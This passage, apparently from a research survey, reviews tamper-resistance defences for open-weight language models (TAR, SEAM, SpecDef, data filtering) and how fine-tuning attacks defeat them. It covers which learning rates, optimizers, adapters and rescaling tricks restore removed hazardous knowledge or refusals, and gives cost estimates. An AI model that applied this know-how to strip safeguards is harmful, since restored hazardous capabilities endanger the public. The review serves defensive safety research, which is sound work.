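where $\mathcal{A}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack. The tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model still does badly on hazardous text. The two constants $\lambda$ set the balance between resistance and general ability.

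The inner loop simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model for 64 steps, usually on hazardous text, and computes the gradient of the tamper-resistance loss at several points along the way. To make the model more resistant, the outer loop averages those gradients, adds the gradient of the retain loss and updates the starting weights. It then discards the attacked copy and starts again. In the main experiments, the outer loop ran 750 times, for a total of about 48,000 simulated attack steps.

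The retain loss combines ordinary training on general text with a penalty for changing the model's activations on that text.

Tamirisa and colleagues first used the negative of the attacker's loss as the tamper-resistance loss. The model learned to make the attacker's loss explode during the first few attack steps, but the loss stayed low in later steps. Maximizing entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its predictions, worked better and kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack. Entropy is highest when every token has the same probability. Llama 3 chooses among 128,256 tokens, so the attacker's loss is then $\ln(128{,}256)\approx11.8$ whatever the correct token is.

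### The first-order shortcut

To update the starting weights exactly, the defender would have to work out how a change at the start of an attack affects its end. Consider a single step of gradient descent, $\theta'=\theta-\eta\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)$. By the chain rule, the gradient that the defender needs is

$$\nabla_\theta\,L_{\text{TR}}(\theta')=(I-\eta H)\,g',$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $H$ is the Hessian of the harmful loss at $\theta$, and $g'$ is the gradient of the tamper-resistance loss at the attacked weights. A 64-step attack contributes 64 such factors, which is too much computation for a large model. SOPHON and TAR therefore leave out the Hessian. They calculate $g'$ at the attacked weights and apply it to the starting weights as it is.

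The shortcut does not account for how much of the defender's change the attack would undo. Suppose that $\eta$ times the curvature is 0.1 in one direction and 0.001 in another. On a quadratic surface, each attack step keeps 90 per cent of a change in the first direction and 99.9 per cent in the second. After 64 steps, about 0.1 per cent of the first change remains, compared with 94 per cent of the second. The exact gradient would concentrate on the flatter direction, where the change lasts. The shortcut treats both directions alike, so it makes changes that the attack will reverse.

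The defender still finds out whether an update worked, because the next simulated attack starts from the new weights. Only the direction of each update is approximate. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may make SOPHON less accurate.

### What TAR achieved

Tamirisa and colleagues ran up to 26 attacks on each model, most of them 500 steps long. In the table, WMDP scores labeled "after" are averages over the attacks, and MMLU accuracy excludes subjects related to the forget set.

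| Subject | Unprotected model, WMDP (%) | RMU after attacks (%) | TAR before attacks (%) | TAR after attacks (%) | MMLU, unprotected / TAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 / 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 / 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 / 60.7 |

On average, the attacks restored most of what RMU had removed but little of what TAR had removed. But TAR lowered MMLU scores by an average of 10.6 points, compared with between one and two for RMU. A lower setting of $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ reduced the drop for the biology model to about five points, but the average score after attacks rose to 39.9 per cent.

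Where TAR kept the hazardous score low, the attacked model also did badly on general questions. Much of the protection may therefore come from the attack breaking the model. One variant, trained without the initial unlearning step, scored 47.3 per cent on hazardous biology questions before the attacks and averaged 35.5 per cent after attacks that fine-tuned it on hazardous text.

Tamirisa and colleagues warn that people with harmless aims could damage the model in the same way if their data contained some of the forget set. Fine-tuning the biology-protected model on economics did not cause this damage. Its score on economics questions rose from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent, and its score on hazardous biology rose by only two points.

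TAR helped less when the aim was to protect refusals. After harmful fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time against the TAR model and 72.5 per cent against the ordinary model. Before fine-tuning, they succeeded more often against the TAR model (31.4 per cent) than against the ordinary model (14.7 per cent).

### Hundreds or thousands of steps?

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) first wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They had run 28 attacks, most of 1,000 steps and some of 5,000. In the version of the paper published in 2025, they claim resistance to only hundreds of steps.

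Another research group had found that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the attacker's training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a software fault that had overridden their random seeds, so their test attacks had used only data orders already used in the simulated attacks. After they corrected the fault, the loss stayed on a high plateau for 500 steps in all five runs, which differed only in data order. Between 500 and 1,000 steps, the loss varied from run to run.

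Even 500 steps is about eight times the length of the simulated attacks. In a comparison of simulations lasting 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, longer simulations produced longer plateaus. A developer can therefore add some delay by using more computation to run longer simulations.

### SEAM makes harmful training destructive

If an attack on TAR often damages the whole model, a developer could make that damage the goal. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, do this with SEAM, which protects refusals and leaves the knowledge in place. SEAM does not run a long simulated attack. It compares $g_h$, the gradient of the loss on harmful requests with compliant answers, with $g_b$, the gradient of the loss on harmless requests and answers. A small harmful step changes the harmless loss $L_b$ to approximately

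$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_h)\approx L_b(\theta)-\eta\,\lVert g_h\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert\cos(g_h,g_b).$$

SEAM trains the model to make the cosine between its gradients on harmful and harmless data negative, so that learning to comply with harmful requests raises the loss on harmless data. A second term raises the loss on compliant answers to harmful requests, so an attacker needs more fine-tuning steps and does more damage to the model's general ability. A third term trains the model to refuse. When Wang and colleagues left out the cosine term, harmful fine-tuning had little effect on general ability.

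Minimizing the cosine requires the Hessian's effect on a few directions. For a direction $\delta$, SEAM estimates it from two gradients:

$$H\delta\approx\frac{g(\theta+\epsilon\delta)-g(\theta)}{\epsilon}.$$

Wang and colleagues used $\epsilon=0.001$. Much larger values made the approximation inaccurate, and much smaller ones caused rounding errors. SEAM keeps some of the curvature information that TAR discards, but measures it only at the current weights, so the objective doesn't guarantee that the two gradients will still oppose each other later in an attack. The cosine also ignores the gradients' lengths, so harmful steps do little damage at first if $g_b$ is very short.

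In the main test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for 250 steps on 1,000 harmful examples. The harmfulness score comes from a classifier that rates the model's answers. The general score averages four tests of knowledge and reasoning, and was about 51 before the attack with or without SEAM. Each figure is an average of 20 runs.

| Learning rate | Harmfulness, unprotected | Harmfulness, SEAM | General score, unprotected | General score, SEAM |
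|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

The model still refused after weak attacks, and after strong ones it produced strings of disconnected words. The protected model still learned harmless tasks about as well as the original. It classified news slightly less accurately and film reviews slightly more accurately, and it scored 17.3 per cent on mathematics problems, compared with the original's 18.8 per cent.

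As with SpecDef, an attacker who ruins the model can download it again and try other settings, so SEAM works only if every setting strong enough to remove the refusals also ruins the model. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10 and the general score stays above 30. No attack in their main tests met both conditions.

In a separate test, SEAM trained on seven categories of harm and one attack used seven others. At the lowest learning rate, the attack raised harmfulness to 11.7, and the general score was 49.7. Wang and colleagues still describe SEAM as effective in this test, and it did reduce harmfulness, which reached 27.1 in the unprotected model.

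Self-destruction also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless training data. When a fifth of the examples were harmful, the general score stayed at 50.8, presumably because the harmless examples repaired the damage. Harmfulness rose to 9.5, just under the threshold, compared with 76.6 for the unprotected model. Attacks designed to preserve general ability would test SEAM hardest, but Wang and colleagues leave them for future work.

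### Attacks outside the simulation

TAR's scores varied widely between attacks, which the averages do not show. On biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left the model at or below 30 per cent, two reached 43 and 44 per cent, and the other six reached between 52 and 68. The unprotected model scored 70.5. The attacks simulated during training had all updated every weight, at one of two learning rates. The attacks that recovered most trained only low-rank adapters or used a learning rate below both of those. TAR did better on the other two subjects, where no attack raised the score above 38 per cent.

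TAR's objective allows such gaps because it minimizes the average tamper-resistance loss over the simulated attacks, whereas the hitting time depends on the fastest attack. If nine attacks out of ten fail completely and the tenth succeeds, the defence has failed even though the average looks good.

Resistance seems to carry over to longer attacks more easily than to different kinds of attack. If a simulated run ends on a plateau, further steps of the same kind have little gradient to follow, so the model can resist attacks longer than the simulated one. Using a different learning rate or training only adapters takes the weights to other parts of the surface, where the defender never measured the loss. New data on the same subject mattered less. Two attacks on TAR used hazardous biology text from a collection not used in the simulation, and both left the score at 24 per cent.

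Once an attack is known to work, a developer can add it to the simulation. Tamirisa and colleagues did this with a two-stage attack that used both general and hazardous text. The attack restored biology accuracy to 58.7 per cent when the simulation left it out, but to only 29.7 per cent when the simulation included a shorter version. The average over all 26 attacks also fell, from 44.9 to 35.2 per cent, so the extra training helped against other attacks too. After release, however, attackers can keep looking for methods that the simulation missed, and the developer can no longer add them.

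TAR may not help other kinds of model either, since it did not make the image classifiers that Siddiqui and colleagues tested any more resistant. In later tests of refusal, *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) found at least one highly effective attack against every model examined, including one protected with TAR.

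## How many steps do these defences add when they are tested alike?

In the same relearning test, nine defended language models needed between 20 and 66 steps to pass the target score at the best of five learning rates, compared with 10 for the unmodified model. Much larger published figures often come from tests with a low learning rate, different training data or a narrow set of attacks. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data may delay recovery for longer, but the evidence for this comes from a different base model.

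### What a step count depends on

Two defences can be compared only if they use the same test and target score. The target matters because a model can gain points on a multiple-choice test without learning the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the WMDP biology questions, so a model fine-tuned on such questions could pass a target of 45 per cent by learning that habit alone. *Deep Ignorance* added two stricter tests. One dropped the questions that three other models all guessed correctly from the options alone, which left 868, and the other had the model rate each answer without seeing the alternatives.

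The attacked model also has to remain useful. When Hossain and colleagues chose attack settings only to maximize harmful answers, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 59 to 18 per cent. A model with that much damage may comply with a dangerous request but give little help.

An attacker can choose the learning rate, optimizer, batch size (the number of examples per step) and training data, so a fair test searches over these and reports the fastest run that leaves a working model. It also repeats each run with several random seeds, because the order of the training data can change the result by more than the defence does.

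### How one learning rate can flatter a defence

Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful requests and counted the steps until a classifier flagged more than 60 per cent of the answers. The table compares an undefended Llama-3.1-8B with models protected by RepNoise and TAR.

| Learning rate | Undefended | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 293 | Not reached in 2,597 steps (10% harmful) | Not reached in 2,597 steps (58% harmful) |
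| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 96 | 216 | 103 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 63 | 130 | 76 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 40 | 63 | 46 |

RepNoise looks like a strong defence at the lowest rate, but it adds only 23 steps at the highest. TAR adds between 6 and 13 steps at the three higher rates, although at the lowest rate it too would have passed a test of more than 2,500 steps.

An attacker loses nothing by trying the higher rates, so the bottom row is the fairest summary of these two defences. The top row mainly reflects slow training, since even the undefended model took seven times as many steps there as at the highest rate.

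### The common relearning test

In their main comparison, Rosati and colleagues tested models that had unlearned hazardous biology. They downloaded the defended models that other research groups had published, which avoided the risk of testing poor copies of their methods. They fine-tuned all the weights on 1,020 WMDP biology questions and tested the models on 255 others.

Every run used AdamW with six questions per step and lasted at most 510 steps, or three passes through the questions. As in the SpecDef tests, a run stopped early at 60 per cent or when perplexity doubled. The table gives the average and standard deviation over three seeds. Where no standard deviation is given, all three runs ended at the same check. A percentage in brackets is the score after 510 steps.

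| Model | Starting score (%) | Rate $10^{-6}$ | Rate $5\times10^{-6}$ | Rate $10^{-5}$ | Rate $3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2 | 93 ± 5 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4 | 120 | 33 ± 5 | 23 ± 5 | 20 |
| Circuit Breakers | 25.1 | 300 ± 181 | 33 ± 5 | 23 ± 5 | 23 ± 5 |
| RMU | 25.9 | Not reached (55.8%) | 40 | 30 | 23 ± 5 |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | Not reached (46.8%) | 40 | 30 | 33 ± 15 |
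| SimNPO (a simpler NPO) | 33.7 | Not reached (49.9%) | 63 ± 5 | 40 ± 10 | 30 ± 10 |
| NPO | 28.2 | Not reached (50.6%) | 66 ± 11 | 40 | 46 ± 25 |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5 | Not reached (45.6%) | 73 ± 11 | 43 ± 5 | 63 ± 11 |
| TAR | 29.0 | Not reached (30.7%) | 126 ± 20 | 66 ± 5 | 66 ± 25 |
| Gradient difference | 22.7 | Not reached (44.4%) | 223 ± 248 | 70 ± 26 | 50 ± 17 |

At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, seven of the nine defended models stayed below the target for the whole run, and TAR's score rose by less than two points. At $10^{-5}$, they all passed 60 per cent within 70 steps on average. At each model's fastest rate, the original took 10 steps, and ELM added 10 to that, NPO 30 and TAR 56. SpecDef has no comparable figure because all its runs diverged by the first check.

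The original model needed to gain only 12 points and the ELM model 40, yet at $10^{-5}$ they took almost the same number of steps. Starting scores also explain little of the difference between the defences, since the ELM model began with the lowest score and was among the quickest to recover.

The target is higher than the original model's score, so the test measures more than the return of lost knowledge. Training on 1,020 questions from the benchmark teaches the model how such questions work, including shortcuts like choosing the longest answer. An attacker who trained on scientific papers would get less of this help and might need more steps.

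The models may also have different bases. Rosati and colleagues give the base as Llama 3.1 in one place and Llama 3 in another, and explain that the choice depended on what each defence's developers had used. Differences of a few steps between defences therefore mean little.

### Is SAM's gain larger than chance?

Fan and colleagues found a clear benefit from SAM in short relearning runs, but in the common test the benefit is too small to distinguish from variation between seeds. At $10^{-5}$, NPO took 40 steps in all three runs and NPO with SAM averaged 43. Rosati and colleagues checked the score every 10 steps, so this gap means that one of the three SAM runs finished one check later.

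At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, the gap was 7 steps and each method had a spread of 11. At $8\times10^{-6}$, which is not in the table, both methods averaged 46 steps. The largest gap was 17 steps, at $3\times10^{-5}$, where NPO's spread was 25.

SAM did better at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. After 510 steps the SAM model had reached 45.6 per cent and the plain NPO model 50.6, with spreads of 1.4 and 2.2 points. Flattening the loss surface may therefore slow an attacker who uses a very low learning rate, but the attacker could raise it.

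The results for gradient difference show how misleading an average over three seeds can be. Its average of 223 steps at $5\times10^{-6}$ could come from two runs of about 80 steps and one that hit the 510-step limit. When Rosati and colleagues ran the same model again for another experiment, the average was 126 steps.

### The schedule, the optimizer and the batch size

The learning rates in the table are peak values. In each run, the rate climbed from near zero over the first tenth of the schedule, or about 51 steps, so most successful runs at $10^{-5}$ ended before reaching the peak. If AdamW's progress is roughly proportional to the sum of the learning rates over all steps, the original model's 20 steps are equivalent to about 4 at the peak rate, and TAR's 66 to about 40. By that measure, TAR slowed recovery tenfold, compared with about threefold in raw steps. A different schedule could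 change both the counts and the ratios between them.

Changing the optimizer has a larger effect. With Muon, the NPO model had not reached 60 per cent after 765 steps at any of three learning rates. Someone who tested only Muon could report that NPO resists relearning for more than 765 steps, even though AdamW needs only 40. Muon was also slow on the undefended model, which took 190 steps at the highest learning rate. That model was still relearning faster as the rate rose, so the rates tested were probably too low to show how fast Muon can be.

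Sophia's step counts were much closer to AdamW's. At its lowest learning rate, Sophia took 26 steps on the original model, 46 on RMU, 60 on NPO and 86 on TAR. With AdaHessian, every TAR run diverged at all three learning rates. AdamW at its best learning rate was at least as fast as the other three optimisers against every defence tested with all four.

The amount of computation in a step depends on the batch size. A step on 160 questions takes about 27 times as much computation as a step on six, so two papers can report the same number of steps for attacks that use very different amounts of computation.

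### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer can also try to keep a capability out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by filtering text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 hazardous documents, and a simple search flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. More than 90 per cent of documents passed without further review. In one version of the filter, a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The stronger version discarded every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the pretraining data. The filtering needed less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

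The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter, and saw no loss of ability outside biology from filtering. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous scientific text at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. Models protected by Circuit Breakers withstood it for less than a tenth as long. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breakers but did not restore biology knowledge in the filtered models.

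Rosati and colleagues ran their own test on the model with the stronger filter. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, its score rose from 40.8 to 47.6 per cent after 510 steps. At $3\times10^{-5}$, it passed 60 per cent after 126 steps, with a spread of 20. This was the slowest result at that rate, taking about twice as many steps as TAR, although the filtered model started with a higher score than any of the unlearned ones.

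The drop from 10,000 steps to 126 has several possible causes. One attack used scientific papers and the other used questions from the benchmark itself. *Deep Ignorance* also scored its models on the stricter tests, where guessing habits help less. The filtered model's starting score of 40.8 per cent is lower than the score from always choosing the longest answer, so it may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests more than knowledge of biology.

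The filtered model is hard to compare with the Llama models because it is a different network, trained differently, and its developers did not try to match the best models of its size. It also needs a higher learning rate. According to Rosati and colleagues, even the unfiltered version trains effectively only at $10^{-5}$ and above, while Llama trains from $10^{-6}$. The run that failed after 510 steps therefore used the lowest workable rate for that network. Most of the unlearned models also failed at Llama's lowest workable rate.

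A fair baseline would be the unfiltered version of the same network, trained at the same two rates. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 126 steps comes from the filter and how much from the network itself learning slowly.

Batch size mattered here as well. With an effective batch of 160 questions, the filtered model passed 60 per cent at $10^{-5}$ in about 200 steps. Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may leave a model with noisy gradients on harmful data, and that larger batches would average out the noise. More training could also explain the result. If each step used all 160 questions, the run processed about 32,000, ten times as many as the failed run.

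Step counts also do not measure whether filtered models can use information supplied in the prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, these models could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit Breakers blocked this, but no defence or combination of defences in the paper withstood fine-tuning followed by such prompts.

### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to measure the most damage an attacker can do, so it has no step counts. They applied nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences. Eight of the attacks fine-tune the weights, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth alters the model's internal representations while it runs. An automated search tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack. They reported the highest harmfulness score among the runs that lost no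 more than a tenth of the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for answers that are specific and convincing as well as compliant.

Every model had at least one attack that pushed the score above 0.74. For the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the worst case was 0.88. Two of the five defences helped a little:

| Model | Worst case | Average over malicious attacks | Average over harmless fine-tuning | MMLU-Pro before attack |
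|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.35 | about 0.45 |
| CRL | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.26 | about 0.45 |
| TAR | 0.76 | not given here | not given here | about 0.18 |

CRL, which builds on Circuit Breakers, reduced the harm from harmless fine-tuning but made almost no difference against malicious attacks. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, but the model lost more than half of its MMLU-Pro accuracy. About 8 points of that loss came from failing to follow the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. Specific and convincing answers get higher harmfulness scores, so some of TAR's apparent safety may come from the model being less capable.

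Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three 8-billion-parameter models. Booster, CRL and two others left the average score under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered that score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. The other two defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy below 10 per cent, and the attacks still produced scores of at least 0.70.

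Some of these defences work against the weaker attacks their developers had in mind. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps, with only 2 per cent harmful data, and tuned Booster against it. Qwen3-8B's score after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no tuned defence kept the score below 0.82.

TamperBench tests whether models keep refusing harmful requests, so its results do not apply directly to removed knowledge. They do support searching over attack settings, since defences that looked strong in their developers' tests mostly failed under this search.

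### Several hundred steps, and what they cost

Casper and colleagues estimate that the best tamper-resistant methods withstand only several hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning when outsiders test them. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Part of that gap comes from counting examples instead of steps, since 10,000 examples at 16 per step is only 625 steps. The figures from Rosati and colleagues are even lower, perhaps because their attacker trained on questions from the benchmark and could pick the best learning rate.

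The long attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. If that was one run of 10,000 steps, each step took about 6 seconds. The table uses this rough speed to convert other step counts into time, and assumes a rental price of $3 per processor per hour.

| Steps | Corresponding result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Original Llama at $10^{-5}$ | 2 minutes | $0.20 |
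| 66 | TAR at its fastest rate | 7 minutes | $0.70 |
| 126 | Filtered model at $3\times10^{-5}$ | 13 minutes | $1.30 |
| 500 | Roughly "several hundred" | 51 minutes | $5 |
| 10,000 | Full attack in *Deep Ignorance* | 17 hours | $100 |

The times for the relearning test are probably too high, because each of its steps used six short questions, while a step in *Deep Ignorance* used up to about 33,000 tokens. But the table leaves out the time needed to load and test the model and search for good settings. Forty trials of 66 steps would cost about $27. A model ten times larger would need roughly ten times as much computation per step.

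The longest attack runs for 10,000 steps and uses 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 550 billion used in pretraining. An attacker who had to run every step would still need only a small fraction of the compute required to train a model from scratch.

Training data could cost an attacker far more than the extra training steps. The WMDP questions cost more than $200,000 to write, or about $55 each, so commissioning 1,020 similar ones would cost around $56,000. The attackers in these tests had suitable data for free.

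## Can any loss-surface defence guarantee slow recovery?

None of the defences described so far has a proof that recovery will be slow against an attacker who can choose how to train. Two 2026 papers led by Domenic Rosati explain why two obvious ways of getting such a proof fail, though neither result covers every defence. One way is to raise curvature so high that training breaks down, and the other is to show that the released model holds no harmful information.

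### Unlimited curvature has to come from the weights

In February, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues proved two theorems about defences like SpecDef, which raise curvature while leaving the model's outputs unchanged. The first theorem assumes that no training input exceeds some fixed size, that the activation functions (the simple operations between layers) hardly amplify their inputs, and that the first and second derivatives of these functions never go much above 1. Under these conditions, a defender can push the largest curvature above any chosen value only by changing the weight matrices.

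The three-weight model used earlier to explain SpecDef shows why. One entry of its Hessian is $bx$, a weight times an input. Since the input has a maximum size, the entry can grow without limit only if the weight does. The proof applies the same reasoning to each factor in the Hessian of a deep network. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues argue that the conditions hold for ordinary language models, though an unusual architecture might not meet them.

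The second theorem concerns the cost of undoing such a defence. Let $M$ be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in the protected model. By making the model roughly $k$ times larger, an attacker can keep its outputs the same and reduce that value to

$$M^{1/k}.$$

If $M$ is one million, $k=2$ brings it down to 1,000, $k=3$ to 100 and $k=6$ to 10. The attacker's work grows linearly with $k$, so a defender who wants to double that work has to square $M$.

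Rosati, Zeng and colleagues conclude that controlling curvature cannot provide security against an attacker who knows about it. The theorem sets an upper limit on how much work the attacker must do, and a method that takes less work may exist. They also acknowledge that SpecDef has a more direct weakness. As explained earlier, SpecDef also doesn't guarantee a minimum number of steps.

### What undoing the defence cost

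The theorem is about singular values and does not prove that the enlarged model relearns quickly, so the researchers also tested whether it does. They used SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, which produces no text in response to harmful requests. Without SpecDef, 10 steps of fine-tuning removed this safeguard. They applied SpecDef to every layer, which grew the model from 360 million to 876 million parameters, and measured how much larger it had to become before fine-tuning worked again.

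| SpecDef multiplier | Reported increase in size | Increase expected if cost grew with the logarithm of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 4 times | 4 times |
| 1,000,000 | about 6 times | 4.8 times |
| 10,000,000 | about 10 times | 5.6 times |

The last column is calculated from the first measurement, on the assumption that the attacker can always tolerate the same largest singular value. The enlargement the attacker actually needed rose faster. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues explain that moderately large singular values in many layers multiply one another, so the attacker has to reduce each of them further. In Llama-3.1-8B, where they protected only one layer, a much smaller enlargement was enough even at a multiplier of one billion. Recovery then took 30 steps, compared with 80 for the unprotected model.

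The paper gives the increases relative to the protected model, but the factor of 10 does not match its other figures. The largest model had 4.99 billion parameters, 5.7 times as many as the protected model and about 14 times as many as the original. Memory use also rose by a factor of 5.7, from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the time per step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

This overhead is trivial for such a small model. If an 8-billion-parameter model also had to grow 14-fold, it would reach about 110 billion parameters and need several data-centre processors to train, which would be a more serious obstacle than a few hundred extra steps. But SpecDef had already more than doubled the size of the small model, and every ordinary user would have to run the larger model too.

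### Why removing information is not enough

A developer might instead hope that a model with no information about a harmful task must be slow to learn it. In October, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues examined whether this lack of information could serve as a certificate. A certificate converts some quantity $\gamma(\theta)$, measured at release, into a number $B$ such that every attack of a given kind must take at least $B$ steps. They considered two quantities: how much the weights reveal about the harmful dataset, and how much the model's internal representation reveals about the correct answers.

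Their first argument uses function-preserving reparameterization. Rescaling the weights in this way changes neither quantity, so a certificate has to give the same number for every rescaled version of a model. The number also has to be true of the version that recovers fastest. If $T_g(\theta)$ stands for the weights after rescaling $g$, then

$$B(\gamma(\theta))\;\le\;\inf_{g}\;\tau^{\epsilon}\big(T_g(\theta);\mathcal{A}\big),$$

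where $\tau^\epsilon$ is the hitting time defined at the start.

In one experiment, researchers trained BERT-Tiny to lose its ability to tell two kinds of news story apart, then measured how many steps it took to relearn this. One version needed 280 steps. A rescaled version with the same outputs needed 25, so no certificate based on information could promise more than 25 steps for either. These results come from a single pair of runs, each at the best of three learning rates. The highest rate was best for both versions, so an even higher one might have narrowed the gap.

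Under plain gradient descent, rescaling has the same effect as giving different weights different learning rates. Making one group of weights 10 times larger and another 10 times smaller is equivalent to dividing the first group's learning rate by 100 and multiplying the second's by 100. Other optimizers need a separate analysis.

This argument limits a certificate to the fastest version but does not say how fast that version is. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues therefore constructed a model with no harmful information that recovers in one step. Its input $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the correct answer $Y$ is the same as the input. The model outputs $aX$, and the developer releases it with $a=0$. The output is then always zero, so

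$$I(Y;\,aX)=0.$$

Suppose the harmful loss is $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$, where the weight $a$ starts at 0. The gradient there is $-1$, so one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 moves $a$ to 1, where the loss is zero. The developer never trained $a$ on harmful data, so the weights contain no information about that data. The model can also have a separate weight for a useful task, which the attack does not change. Any certificate based only on how much information the weights contain about the harmful data must hold for this model, so when that amount is zero, it can guarantee only that recovery takes at least one step.

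The model learns so fast because its input already contains the answer and it lacks only the connection to the output. Suppose instead that the output is $abX$, with weights $a$ and $b$. A model released with $a=0$ and $b=1$ again recovers in one step. A model released with both weights at zero has the same outputs and the same information, but both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights, although a small random change to them would let it start learning.

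Rosati, Carbo and colleagues stress that their result concerns guarantees, and that unlearning and filtering may still slow an attacker in practice.

### The filtered model after rescaling

They also tested the models from *Deep Ignorance*, adding the comparison with an unfiltered model that the common relearning test lacked. They trained the filtered and unfiltered versions on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps of plain gradient descent at a single learning rate.

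| Model | Median steps to 60% accuracy on training questions | Final accuracy on 100 other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 60.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 225 | 42.7 |
| Filtered | 150 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 125 | 54.0 |

Rescaling removed the filtered model's delay on the training questions and reduced its disadvantage on the other questions from about 15 points to 6. The unfiltered model had been trained on all the hazardous text, yet slowing it made it look more resistant than the filtered one.

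The paper suggests that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once researchers account for rescaling, but its experiment does not establish this. The paper argues that the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each model, but the experiment sped up only the filtered one. The results do show that a comparison at one learning rate can depend heavily on how the weights happen to be scaled.

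### Which defences do the results cover?

Of the defences described so far, only SpecDef fits the February theorems closely, because it leaves the outputs unchanged and can raise curvature without limit. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues claim more broadly that any method for delaying harmful training is open to the same attack. But this claim also depends on their view that defenders cannot rely on bad local minima or distance, a view they base on earlier research and have not proved.

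Their own measurements suggest that most defences work differently. They found that the weight matrices of models protected by methods such as RMU, NPO and TAR had singular values much like those of the base model. They attribute the delay to directions in which the harmful loss is flat, and say their framework does not rule out such defences as a class.

The theorems therefore do not cover plateaus, but plateaus did not keep relearning slow in a practical test. Seven defended models had stayed below 60 per cent on the biology questions for 510 steps. After a mild function-preserving rescaling, RMU passed that score in 23 steps, NPO with SAM in 70 and gradient difference in 196. TAR's runs ended after 70 steps on average, though at least one diverged. Most of these figures are close to those from the common relearning test at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, so the rescaling probably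 sped up relearning in much the same way as a higher learning rate does.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues list loss barriers and mode connectivity among the constraints that future work should study. However, a barrier would stop gradient descent only if it surrounded the released weights.

Selective edits such as pruning change what the model computes. A function-preserving change cannot restore a deleted weight, so neither paper offers a way to reverse these edits without training. Rescaling could still alter how quickly training recovers the removed capability. If an attacker can rescale the model with little compute, any guarantee for a pruned model has to hold for the rescaled version that relearns fastest. The same applies to models defended by loss barriers or plateaus.

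Changing a model's internal structure does not necessarily slow training either. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) tests models restructured to resist fine-tuning. With each version at its fastest learning rate, the locked models reached 90 per cent accuracy on SST-2, a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, in 191, 29 and 164 steps at three sizes, compared with 185, 29 and 174 for the ordinary models. The task was harmless, but a lock that works on all training should have slowed it.

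A guarantee would have to limit an attacker's progress at every point along every permitted training run. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues point out that a measurement at release is not enough, because the gradients change as the model learns.

### Accidental and deliberate recovery

How much the lack of a guarantee matters depends on whether the person training the model is trying to defeat the defence.

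Someone who removes a safeguard by accident is training the model for another purpose. A hospital that adapts a model to its records will stop when the model handles them well, and has no reason to look for the learning rate that restores knowledge of pathogens. The safeguard only needs to outlast that training run, so even a modest delay can help. For accidental removal, results under typical training settings are more informative than worst-case results.

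SpecDef is poorly suited to this setting, however, because it would also disrupt the hospital's own training. Defences that leave harmless fine-tuning largely intact, such as BECON, are a better fit.

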